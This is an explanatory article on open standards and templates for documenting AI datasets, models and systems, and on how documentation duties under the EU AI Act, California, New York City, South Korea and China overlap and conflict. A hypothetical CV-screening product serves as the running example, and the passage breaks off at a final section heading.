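# Open standards for documenting AI systems and exchanging the records across jurisdictions

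## What AI documentation consists of and who reads it

AI documentation is written information that describes what an AI product is for, who made it, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and where people should not use it. Electronic components have long come with similar documents, but machine learning had no common form for them until 2018, when researchers published several proposals within a few months of one another. Companies adopted some of them, and legislators in many places have since required documentation. A record is the completed documentation of one dataset, model or system, whether it is a web page, a PDF or a database entry. Each named item in a record, such as "intended use", is a field.

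### Datasets, models and systems

A dataset is a collection of data with a shared format. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, proposes adopting this definition from an international standard. Ten thousand CVs, each with a note of whether the applicant got an interview, would be a dataset. Training on data produces a model, which consists of an arrangement of calculations, called the architecture, and the numbers set by training, called parameters. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable. According to *Recital 97* of the EU's AI Act, one of the law's explanatory paragraphs, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

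The example from here on is an invented CV-screening system, now at version 2.1, which a company sells in the EU, New York City and South Korea. The company licensed the underlying model from another firm rather than training its own. It is a general-purpose model, meaning that it can do many tasks and be built into many products. To screen CVs, it needs instructions, a rule for turning its output into a yes or a no, and an interface that shows recruiters the result.

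Lawyers and engineers do not agree on where a model ends and the system around it begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about the boundary. They suggest that the model consists of parameters and architecture, and that everything else, including the interface for inputs and outputs, belongs to the system. Amironesei and Dunietz make the same distinction, so a filter that checks a model's answers is not part of the model. On this view, AI agents do not need a separate category. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

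Legal duties depend on whether a company provides a model, provides a system or deploys one. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. So the company that sells the CV screener is the provider of a system, the firm that trained the model is the provider of a model, and an employer who runs the screener on applicants is a deployer. Sun and colleagues describe what happens when responsibility has to be assigned along these lines. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because it found that components they had added to the model had elicited the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority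 banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind it, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy applied to the system, while the disputed data may still have been embedded in the model.

A separate record for each object makes such a fault easier to locate. It also helps when parts are reused. One dataset can feed many models and one model can sit inside hundreds of products, so a description of the model that exists only in one product's paperwork doesn't help the makers of the others. The system needs its own record too, because readers can't work out how it behaves from the records of its parts. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) points out that safe components can make an unsafe system, and that a safe system can contain unsafe components. The relevant knowledge is also spread across different parties. The model's developer knows the training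 data, the screener's provider knows how version 2.1 did in testing, and only the employer knows whether recruiters ever overrule it. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides separate templates for data, models and applications. The application record refers to the model and data records, so nobody has to copy facts from one into another.

### The datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the name and idea of *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They were worried about people training models on data whose history they do not know, because a flaw in the data spreads to whatever is built on it. Their examples include three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but wrongly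 for up to 33% of darker-skinned women, and a hiring system that Amazon abandoned because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions in seven groups:

- motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid
- composition: what it contains, how many items, which groups of people, what is missing
- collection: how the data came in, over what period, and whether the people concerned knew and consented
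- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling
- uses, including tasks for which nobody should use the data
- distribution: who may have it and under what licence
- maintenance: who corrects errors and whether old versions stay available

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes a worked datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs that researchers released in 2007 to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. According to the datasheet, 77.5% of the people in it are male and 83.5% are White, based on crowd workers' judgments of the pictures. Nobody asked the subjects for consent. The "uses" section lists high-stakes tasks, such as law enforcement, as ones the dataset should not be used for. A developer considering a police application would learn all this in a few minutes, before building anything.

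Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the questions, partly by watching product teams at two large US technology companies try to answer them. The teams tended to leave an early section on legal and ethical considerations blank, so the researchers spread its questions over the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the facts that bear on compliance. They did not dwell on it, but this second change means the answers can be used under more than one country's laws. Whether and how individuals consented is the same fact everywhere, even though whether the dataset is lawful depends on the country.

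### The model card

An overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper observes that buyers of trained models had no way to find out where the models failed before those failures affected someone. It proposes a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change performance, such as the age of the person in a picture, the camera or the lighting.

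"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, which an ordinary accuracy figure does not provide. It explains the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it employed women and Black people, but the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory.

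One of the paper's two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles, tested on photographs of celebrities. When the results were broken down by age and sex, the program was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it gave that label to people in other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program might be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an application that picks out fun moments in images, and might be a poor choice for a varied public. The CV screener's results can be broken down in the same way. In testing it selected 61 of 350 applicants (about 17%), but this overall rate doesn't show that it selected 40 of 200 men (20%) and 21 of 150 women (14%).

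Both formats caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each paper has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They were also writing about models that do one thing, and *EvalCards* (2025) finds that their template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which are central to reporting on general-purpose models.

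### From models to whole systems

Arnold and colleagues at IBM posted their proposal for FactSheets two months before the model card paper. A FactSheet describes a finished AI service as a customer encounters it. Their example is a speech-to-speech translation service, which may contain separate models for recognising speech, translating text and producing a voice, none of which the customer sees. FactSheets are modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport in which a manufacturer states, based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. FactSheets add questions about security and the service's history. Suppliers may answer "proprietary", which makes the form easier for companies to accept but less useful to everyone else. If another organisation supplied a component, that organisation's FactSheet would ideally be included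 in the larger one.

System cards are another extension of the idea, and *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) lists them among about a dozen competing formats. The term goes back at least to a 2022 proposal for making the architecture of AI systems visible. Today it mostly refers to the reports that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new general-purpose model. These are far longer than Mitchell's two pages and give much of their space to dangerous abilities, misbehaviour in tests and the safeguards the laboratory has added. Each laboratory decides what to include, so the reports are hard to compare.

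Documentation of whole systems is the least settled. Amironesei and Dunietz cover only datasets and models, leaving systems to future work because they consider practice there less mature. This is awkward because employers buy whole systems, and job applicants encounter them.

### The readers

A regulator reads a record to check whether a company has met its obligations, and wants the facts in the same order from every company. A deployer wants to know whether the product will work in its own setting. Arnold and colleagues describe a gap in expertise between the data scientists who build a service and its buyers, who are usually software developers and cannot judge its inner workings. The employer considering the CV screener would want to know which occupations and languages the tests covered, because Chmielinski and colleagues warn that a system developed in one country may work badly in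 another.

An auditor needs enough detail to repeat a test and get the same number, including which applicants and which version of the system were tested and what counted as "selected". Rejected applicants have little use for this detail. Mitchell and colleagues expect people affected by a model to use its card to understand how the model works and to seek a remedy, and a plain explanation and a contact address help more with that than a table of error rates.

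Competitors also read public records, looking for details the provider would rather keep secret, such as data sources, training methods and hints of future products. Attackers search the records for weak points. Gebru and colleagues admit that a datasheet can expose its publisher to legal risk. Amironesei and Dunietz therefore expect public records to contain less than those given to customers or regulators. They advise building records from separable parts, so that a part can be shortened or left out without rewriting the rest.

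### PDFs, schemas and open standards

Most of the formats described so far produce a document for people. Suppose the CV screener's provider publishes a PDF with the sentence "In testing, version 2.1 selected 40 of 200 men and 21 of 150 women." A program that opens the file finds letters and their positions on a page. In a machine-readable record the same facts might look like this:

```
"version": "2.1",
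"men":   { "tested": 200, "selected": 40 },
"women": { "tested": 150, "selected": 21 }
```

A program can now find the number of women tested, compute both selection rates and compare them with those of fifty other products. The EU's Open Data Directive (*Chapter I General Provisions*) defines a machine-readable format as one from which software can easily extract individual facts. Datasheets and model cards don't meet this definition. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) says their question-and-answer form is hard for machines to process and therefore hard to manage and search. Language models have since become good at extracting figures from prose, which weakens this objection somewhat. But software can't recover details the author never wrote down, such as whether "selected" meant an interview or only a second look.

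A schema deals with that by formally listing the fields a record may or must contain, the type of each (a date, a whole number, free text) and the relations between them. A schema for the three lines above could require a definition of "selected" and reject any record in which more women were selected than tested. Such checks help even careful authors. The sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as 5,749 in its text and 5,649 in its table. The first figure must be right, because the datasheet also counts 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749. A one-line rule would have caught the error, although no rule would catch a false number that a provider typed in both places.

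Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the writing of datasheets because they wanted authors to stop and think about each answer. They did not intend datasheets to replace schemas, and the same record can be both carefully written and machine-readable. A person can write a considered paragraph on intended use, and software can store it in a field with that name. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing both a human-readable and a machine-readable record, and they allow free text in the machine-readable one.

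A schema helps only those who share it. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may read and build software for without the owner's permission. If such a standard fixes both the schema and the file syntax, one company's software can read another's records. A public body could then load those records directly into a register, a database of AI systems that it keeps and opens fully or partly to the public.

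### The same facts, several times over

The CV screener's provider and its customers must between them comply with the EU's AI Act, New York City's rules on automated hiring tools and South Korea's AI law, which use different terms and have different requirements for who receives which information. Many of the facts are the same in each document, such as the provider's name, the version, the purpose and the test results for men and women. Without a shared format, someone has to enter them in each document separately. When a new version changes a figure such as 21 of 150, someone has to update every copy, and if they miss one, two authorities hold different accounts of the same product.

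NIST reports that many organisations, especially in industry, expect standardised documentation to reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read records, but its draft includes no measurements of this effect. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (revised 2026), Buckley, Byrne and colleagues go further and propose a single open global standard for exchanging information about AI systems. Each jurisdiction would build its own requirements on this standard, even if they conflicted with other jurisdictions' requirements. In their example, one hiring system is listed in several registers under the same identification code, but each register shows different test results because the local rules differ. How much data entry this would save the CV screener's provider depends on how far the three jurisdictions require the same facts.

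## Finding out what each jurisdiction requires

The CV screener's provider can use a table with one row for each duty to work out how far the requirements of its three jurisdictions overlap. Each row records who owes the document, who receives it, when it is due and what it must contain. Filling in a row requires reading four parts of a law: the definitions, which determine whether the law covers the product and the company; the article that imposes the duty; the annex or regulator's rule that lists the contents; and the closing provisions, which give the dates.

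The dates need the most care. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act as published in 2024 still gives the old date. The European Commission's *Article 11* page shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, so it is a safer place to start than a saved copy.

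### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The provider of such a system must write technical documentation before putting it on the market, and must then keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the minimum contents:

1. a general description, including the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions
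2. how the provider developed the system: design choices, architecture, computing resources, data, human oversight, tests and cybersecurity
3. how the system works and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes
4. why the chosen performance metrics suit this system
5. the risk management system
6. changes made over the system's life
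7. the harmonised standards applied, or else a detailed description of how the provider met the requirements without them
8. a copy of the declaration that the system conforms to EU law
9. the plan for monitoring performance after sale

A good datasheet and model card would supply much of this, and Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. But it also requires information that neither format was designed to hold. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. The provider must explain how it used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems, which for the CV screener means the licensed model. It must also justify its choice of metrics. For example, the share of men and women selected is easy to calculate, but it does not show whether the screener picked the applicants who could do the job.

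Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and the law presumes that anyone who follows them complies with the requirements they cover. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development. Until more arrive, providers will mostly have to describe their own solutions in detail, each in its own way.

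Few people will read the resulting documentation. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, an outside body can currently take part in the pre-sale check only for biometric systems, so the CV screener's provider assesses its own product and keeps the documentation in case a national authority asks for it. Under the Omnibus, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, but the Act does not specify a schema.

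The European Union also lets small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies give the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The Commission has to produce this form, and companies that choose the simplified version must use it. The Commission can also amend Annex IV as technology changes, so every row in the provider's table should show the date it was last checked.

Employers get a separate document, the instructions for use that Article 13 requires for high-risk systems. These must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the provider's identity and contact details, the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, the human oversight it needs, and its maintenance. Annex IV requires most of the same facts, along with a copy of the instructions, in the documentation that proves compliance to the authority. The employer's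 version has to be written differently because a personnel department must be able to understand it.

All this applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as the CV screener. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the delay on missing standards and unprepared national authorities.

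The Omnibus also sets out a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after the deadline, the full set of duties applies. Version 2.1 is already on sale in the EU, so its provider may never have to write Annex IV documentation for it. The one exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged, and a good deal of money depends on whether an update counts as minor or significant. If the licensed model's maker replaces it with a new one in 2028, the screener's provider will have to decide whether that is a significant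 change.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The firm that trained the underlying model has had its own duties since 2 August 2025. If the model was already on the market by that date, the firm has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the model's provider must maintain technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. Annex XI of the Act lists what this documentation must contain, and Annex XII lists the information that the provider must give to companies that build on the model.

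The general descriptions in the two annexes are nearly the same. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, starts with six items: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policies, the release date and means of distribution, the architecture and number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the licence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the same six and adds software versions and how the model interacts with other hardware and software. Under Annex XI, the authorities also get an account of the training process, the computing power and the energy used, while under Annex XII, companies building on the model get what they need to connect to it, such as the maximum size of an input, along with the type and origin of the data and how the model's provider curated it.

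The Act requires the model's provider to give enough information for others to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII does not list test results, however, so people could disagree about whether this information includes, say, error rates for women's CVs. A rule that applies from December 2027 should help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

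The Act leaves the details of model documentation to a voluntary code of practice. The code's transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every general-purpose model (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025, hosted in English by an Italian legal website). It includes a model documentation form that shows whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

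### California's two laws

California's duties also fall mainly on model makers. Both relevant laws took effect on 1 January 2026. An executive order of December 2025 told the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so this part of the table needs checking more often than the rest.

Under AB 2013, the developer of a generative AI system must post on its website a summary of the training data before making the system available to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected and first used the data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

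SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. When or before it releases a model, a developer must publish a transparency report giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a framework for managing these risks and review it every year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The transparency report can be part of a larger document such as a system card or model card, which makes it unusually easy to fit into an existing record.

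Neither law requires anything of the CV screener's provider, since it does not sell in California. But if the licensed model falls under these laws, its maker has to publish facts that the provider would otherwise have to request.

### New York City, South Korea and China

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and, for the CV screener, more demanding. The city has enforced it since July 2023. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion, and it makes the employer or employment agency responsible for complying, not the tool's vendor. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications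 and characteristics the tool will assess.

Under the city's rules, a group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the CV screener's test, the rates were 14% for women and 20% for men, so the impact ratio for women was 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, but these figures would not satisfy it. The audit must also cover seven categories of race and ethnicity, and each combination of these with sex. It should use data from real use of the tool, and an auditor may use test data only when there is too little real data.

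South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Recruitment is among the fields the Act names for "high-impact" AI. A provider must assess in advance whether its product is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the provider must tell users beforehand that the product runs on such AI. It must also manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and, as far as is technically possible, be able to explain the system's results, its main criteria and the data behind it, and it must keep documents showing that it has done so. Products based on generative AI also need a notice to users, so the CV screener probably needs one even if the ministry decides that it is not high-impact.

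China has no single AI law of this kind, so its documentation duties come from several sets of rules. The most relevant are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. When regulators inspect a service, its provider must explain the source, size and type of the training data, the rules for labelling the data and how the algorithm works. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they probably do not apply to a tool sold only to employers.

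### A comparison of eight frameworks

Few people have compared such rules systematically. Howell and Ifayemi did so in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024) for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. They compared eight frameworks: the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, the NIST risk management framework with its supplement on generative AI, the UK's white paper, the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. For each, they noted whether it only called for transparency, required certain practices or required particular documents, and at what stage of a model's life. They also consulted experts and held a workshop in August 2024.

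The documents that came up most often were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. The frameworks also covered broadly the same subjects, including a model's architecture, training data, abilities, tests and appropriate uses. Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflicts, but they attributed this to most of the frameworks containing too little detail to conflict. The Hiroshima code, for instance, called for "transparency reports" with "meaningful information" but did not explain what that was.

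The differences they found concerned who would see the information and which models the rules covered. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, while the Hiroshima code only calls for developers to document their datasets. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities, while the code calls for developers to keep a record of them. The terms and thresholds for powerful models varied too. The EU used the term general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and presumed that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations belonged to that group. The executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequences. The Seoul commitments referred to "frontier AI" and gave no numerical threshold.

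Howell and Ifayemi recommended that governments agree on these thresholds first, because the documentation duties depend on them. They wanted the G7 to develop its code in step with the EU's code of practice, and standards bodies to prioritize common forms for technical documentation and datasets. They also warned against settling for the weakest requirements that everyone could accept.

Two years later, parts of the comparison are out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU's code of practice followed that July, with much more detail than the Act. The OECD now collects companies' answers to a common questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, which is roughly the approach the report favored. But the thresholds still differ. SB 53 uses the executive order's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

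The choice of frameworks matters more for the CV screener. The comparison covered foundation models (also called general-purpose models), and the paper acknowledges that most of the frameworks came from a small group of countries, mainly in the Global North. It included nothing from South Korea or China and no city or state laws. Its finding of little conflict therefore applies to the screener's underlying model but is weak evidence about hiring software.

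### The CV screener's duties in one table

The table below shows how the laws apply to version 2.1 as of December 2026, assuming the underlying model falls under the California laws. It leaves out registration.

| Duty and who owes it | Recipient | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex XI: model's provider | AI Office, on request | Since August 2025; August 2027 for older models | Model description, training process, data, computing power, energy |
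| EU, Annex XII: model's provider | Screener's provider | Same dates | Model description, how to integrate it, types and origin of data |
| EU, Annex IV: screener's provider | National authority, on request | From 2 December 2027, if the design changes significantly after that date | The nine items listed above |
| EU, Article 13: screener's provider | Employer | Same condition; supplied with the system | Purpose, accuracy, limits, human oversight, maintenance |
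| California, AB 2013 and SB 53: model's developer | Public | Since January 2026, by the time of release | Training data summary; intended uses and restrictions; risk assessments from large developers |
| New York City, audit summary: employer | Public | Before use; audit no more than a year old | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations |
| New York City, notice: employer | Applicants living in the city | Ten business days before use | Use of the tool; qualifications and characteristics assessed |
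| South Korea, notice: screener's provider | Employer | Since January 2026, before use | That the product runs on high-impact or generative AI |
| South Korea, safety documents: screener's provider, if high-impact | Ministry, if it investigates | Since January 2026 | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human supervision |

The EU AI Act has the longest list of required documentation, in Annex IV, but it currently requires none of it from the screener's provider. The provider's most urgent paperwork is for South Korea, along with whatever its New York customers need for their audits. It might still reasonably start on Annex IV now, because the screener's next major version will probably need it and test reports are hard to reconstruct two years after the test.

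### Extra fields, different meanings and contradictory commands

Howell and Ifayemi place any pair of frameworks on a scale from identical requirements to requirements that nobody could follow at the same time. They expected most problems to fall in between, where a company can comply with both frameworks but has to do more work. People who write the records face two different problems in that middle range.

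The simpler kind of difference is an extra field that one jurisdiction requires and others don't. New York requires results by race, California requires the date a developer first used each dataset, and the EU requires a model's energy consumption. These requirements don't conflict, so a company can collect all the information and send each recipient the part it requires. The EU already combines requirements this way across its own laws. When a high-risk system also falls under certain product-safety laws, the provider writes a single set of documentation containing what each law requires.

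An extra field can still require much more data. Two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity make 14 combinations. If the 350 applicants in the CV screener's test were spread evenly over them, there would be 25 in each, of whom the tool would select four or five. Selecting one more or one fewer applicant would change a group's selection rate by four percentage points. Filling in New York's fields properly would require a much larger set of applicants.

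A word that means different things in two laws is more dangerous, because the mistake is hard to see. Under the AI Act, the deployer of the CV screener is the employer who uses it. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to others, so the deployer would be the developer. A company that copied its European "deployer" field into a Californian report would name the wrong organisation. "User" can be misread in a similar way. South Korea's Act uses it for whoever receives an AI product, here the employer, and has a separate term for people the product affects. A provider that took "user" to mean the applicant would send its notice to the wrong people.

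The same thing happens with measurements. Annex IV requires accuracy for particular groups, and New York requires impact ratios. Both could end up in a field called "results by sex", but only accuracy depends on someone deciding which applicants the tool should have selected. A screening tool could be equally accurate for men and women and still have an impact ratio of 0.70 if the men in the sample were better qualified. The terms for updates also differ. AB 2013 counts retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance as a substantial modification, but it is far from certain that the EU would call every such update a significant change in design.

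Contradictory requirements are rarer. For the CV screener, the closest example involves data on ethnicity. The Omnibus lets companies use such data to detect bias, but only if they have no alternative. They may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. New York requires an independent auditor to produce results by race and ethnicity. Because the auditor is another party, the provider cannot send it the ethnicity data of European applicants held under this exception. The provider can avoid the conflict by testing on separate groups of applicants, but version 2.1 will then have two sets of results, both correct. People whom Howell and Ifayemi consulted also worried that duties to document personal data might conflict with privacy laws that require companies to hold as little of it as possible, but they did not agree on how serious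 this problem was.

Separate tests do not help when two governments impose conflicting requirements on the same data. The AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to full access to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A provider that keeps its training data in China and sells a high-risk system in the EU could be subject to both rules. If the Chinese authorities refused approval, the provider would have to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets, whatever format its records were in.

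## Writing the dataset, model and system record

Before the CV screener's provider can send facts to an authority or customer, someone has to write them down. In July 2026, Amironesei and Dunietz wrote a draft for NIST with templates for dataset and model records. The templates are meant for public records, which organisations can draw from fuller internal ones. NIST will propose the draft as the basis for an international standard.

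### The fields in the NIST templates

The dataset template has seven fields and the model template has eight. Six appear in both.

| Field | What it covers | Dataset record | Model record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, maker | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable applications | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional | Optional |
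| Composition and provenance | What the data contain and where they came from | Recommended | No such field |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | No such field | Optional |
| Training | Training method and data | No such field | Optional |
| Evaluation | Evidence of quality and fitness for use | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, oversight after release, retirement | Optional | Optional |
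| Governance | Policies and practices the provider followed | Recommended | Recommended |

A record conforms to the draft only if it contains every required field. Organisations should normally fill in the recommended fields too, but a record without them still conforms. Each template has just one required field, so a company could publish only a model's name and version and truthfully claim to follow the draft. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements minimal so that the templates would suit all kinds of organisations, regions and models.

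The templates are stricter about where information goes. Any test results must be in the evaluation field or referenced there, and that field may not contain anything irrelevant. If a conforming record has no evaluation field, the reader therefore knows that it contains no test results, without having to search it. Authors may use free text, figures, subfields or references to other documents within a field, and may add their own top-level fields.

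Usage rights and governance are easy to mix up. Usage rights cover what other people may do with the dataset or model, so a licence clause that forbids using a model for hiring goes there. Governance covers the rules the provider followed, such as the internal review that approved the release. A use that the licence permits but that is still a bad idea belongs under intended use.

An annex gives an example of a profile, which is a published set of additions to the templates. It divides the fields into dozens of subfields and makes more of them compulsory. If a dataset contains personal information, as CVs do, the record must describe that information. If the dataset has a defined purpose, the record must also include evidence that the data suit it. The annex requires less for models. It recommends reporting test results but makes results broken down by group optional, so a record can conform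 even to this stricter version without showing whether anyone compared results for men and women.

### Who writes the record, and when

Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to start documenting at the design stage, when they can already write down what the product is for and where they plan to get the data. They should then correct and expand these entries as plans change and results come in, and keep doing so after release. Saving partial records at milestones also helps, because whoever assembles the public version can refer back to them.

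Some facts are hard to recover later. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out that nobody can tell how people labelled the data, or which legal and ethical reviews took place, just by examining the finished components. In 2028 an engineer could still read the CV screener's yes-or-no rule in the code for version 2.1, but probably couldn't tell why the team chose it or what else they tried.

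The NIST draft also advises against giving the whole job to one person. Specialists should write up their own work, while a coordinator, called a documentarian, tracks progress, asks questions and raises concerns. For the CV screener, the person who ran the test would write down which CVs it included and what counted as "selected". An engineer would describe the yes-or-no rule, and a lawyer would summarise the licence for the underlying model. If the engineer changed the rule after the test, the coordinator should notice that the results no longer described the product.

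All this work takes time, and Amironesei and Dunietz want managers to budget for it and reward it in performance reviews and pay. They also recommend asking the intended readers, including recruiters for the screener, whether they understand the record. A longer record is harder to keep current and may lose non-expert readers. The draft leaves each organisation to balance detail against these drawbacks.

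This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence about how well it works. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 papers with evidence on their use, and found little that directly linked documentation to better management of AI. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers, developers and managers about their TechOps templates. The 13 without a legal background were unaware of the AI Act's documentation duties, and seven interviewees worried that the templates would overwhelm someone who works on a single task.

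Lucaj and colleagues concluded that developers would mainly record what their tools could generate automatically as they worked. That is fine for a software version or a test score, but a person still needs to write down the reasons for a decision, which are the hardest part to reconstruct.

Three interviewees also raised the problem of documenting work they had not been responsible for, such as another company's processing of data they had acquired. The CV screener's provider is in the same position with the licensed model. It can pass on what the model's maker tells it, but should say which facts it has not checked.

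### Four entries for the CV screener

The NIST draft has no filled-in examples yet, and NIST asked reviewers whether to add some. The entries below are invented, and square brackets mark details the provider would have to supply.

The maker of the licensed model is responsible for that model's record. The screener's provider needs a dataset record for the CVs it used in testing, because the draft's definition of an AI dataset includes evaluation data. The provider also needs a record for the screener as a whole. NIST has no template for that, but Amironesei and Dunietz expect much of their model template to work for larger assemblies with some adaptation, so the last three rows use its fields.

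| Record and field | Useless entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test data: composition and provenance | "A large and diverse set of real CVs." | "350 CVs, 200 from men and 150 from women, for [occupations], in [languages], collected between [dates]. Information on sex comes from [source]." |
| Screener: identifying descriptors | "Our latest AI hiring assistant." | "CV screener, version 2.1, released on [date]. Built on [model and version] from [company]. This is version [number] of the record." |
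| Screener: intended use | "Helps companies find the best talent." | "Suggests which applicants a recruiter should consider. Tested only on CVs for [occupations] in [languages]. Unsuitable for rejecting applicants without human review." |
| Screener: evaluation | "Thoroughly tested for bias." | "On [date], version 2.1 selected 40 of 200 men (20%) and 21 of 150 women (14%). 'Selected' means [definition]. The test did not measure whether the selected applicants could do the job." |

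Writers can spot a useless entry by asking whether it would read the same if the product were much worse. For example, "Thoroughly tested for bias" could still be true if the screener had selected 2 of the 150 women.

The useful entries help readers judge how far to trust the figures. The source of the information on sex matters because guessing from first names would put some people in the wrong group. The counts matter because percentages alone don't show how small the test was. With 200 men and 150 women, a measured gap of six percentage points is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true gap anywhere from about 14 points in men's favour to about 2 points in women's.

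The selection rates depend on the provider's instructions and the yes-or-no rule as well as the licensed model. If the provider loosened the rule, more applicants would pass with the same model, and another company that built a screener on that model could get very different rates. The NIST draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone, so on a strict reading the rates do not belong in the evaluation field of a model record. The figures that matter most to applicants therefore have no obvious place in either template.

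### The argument over whole systems

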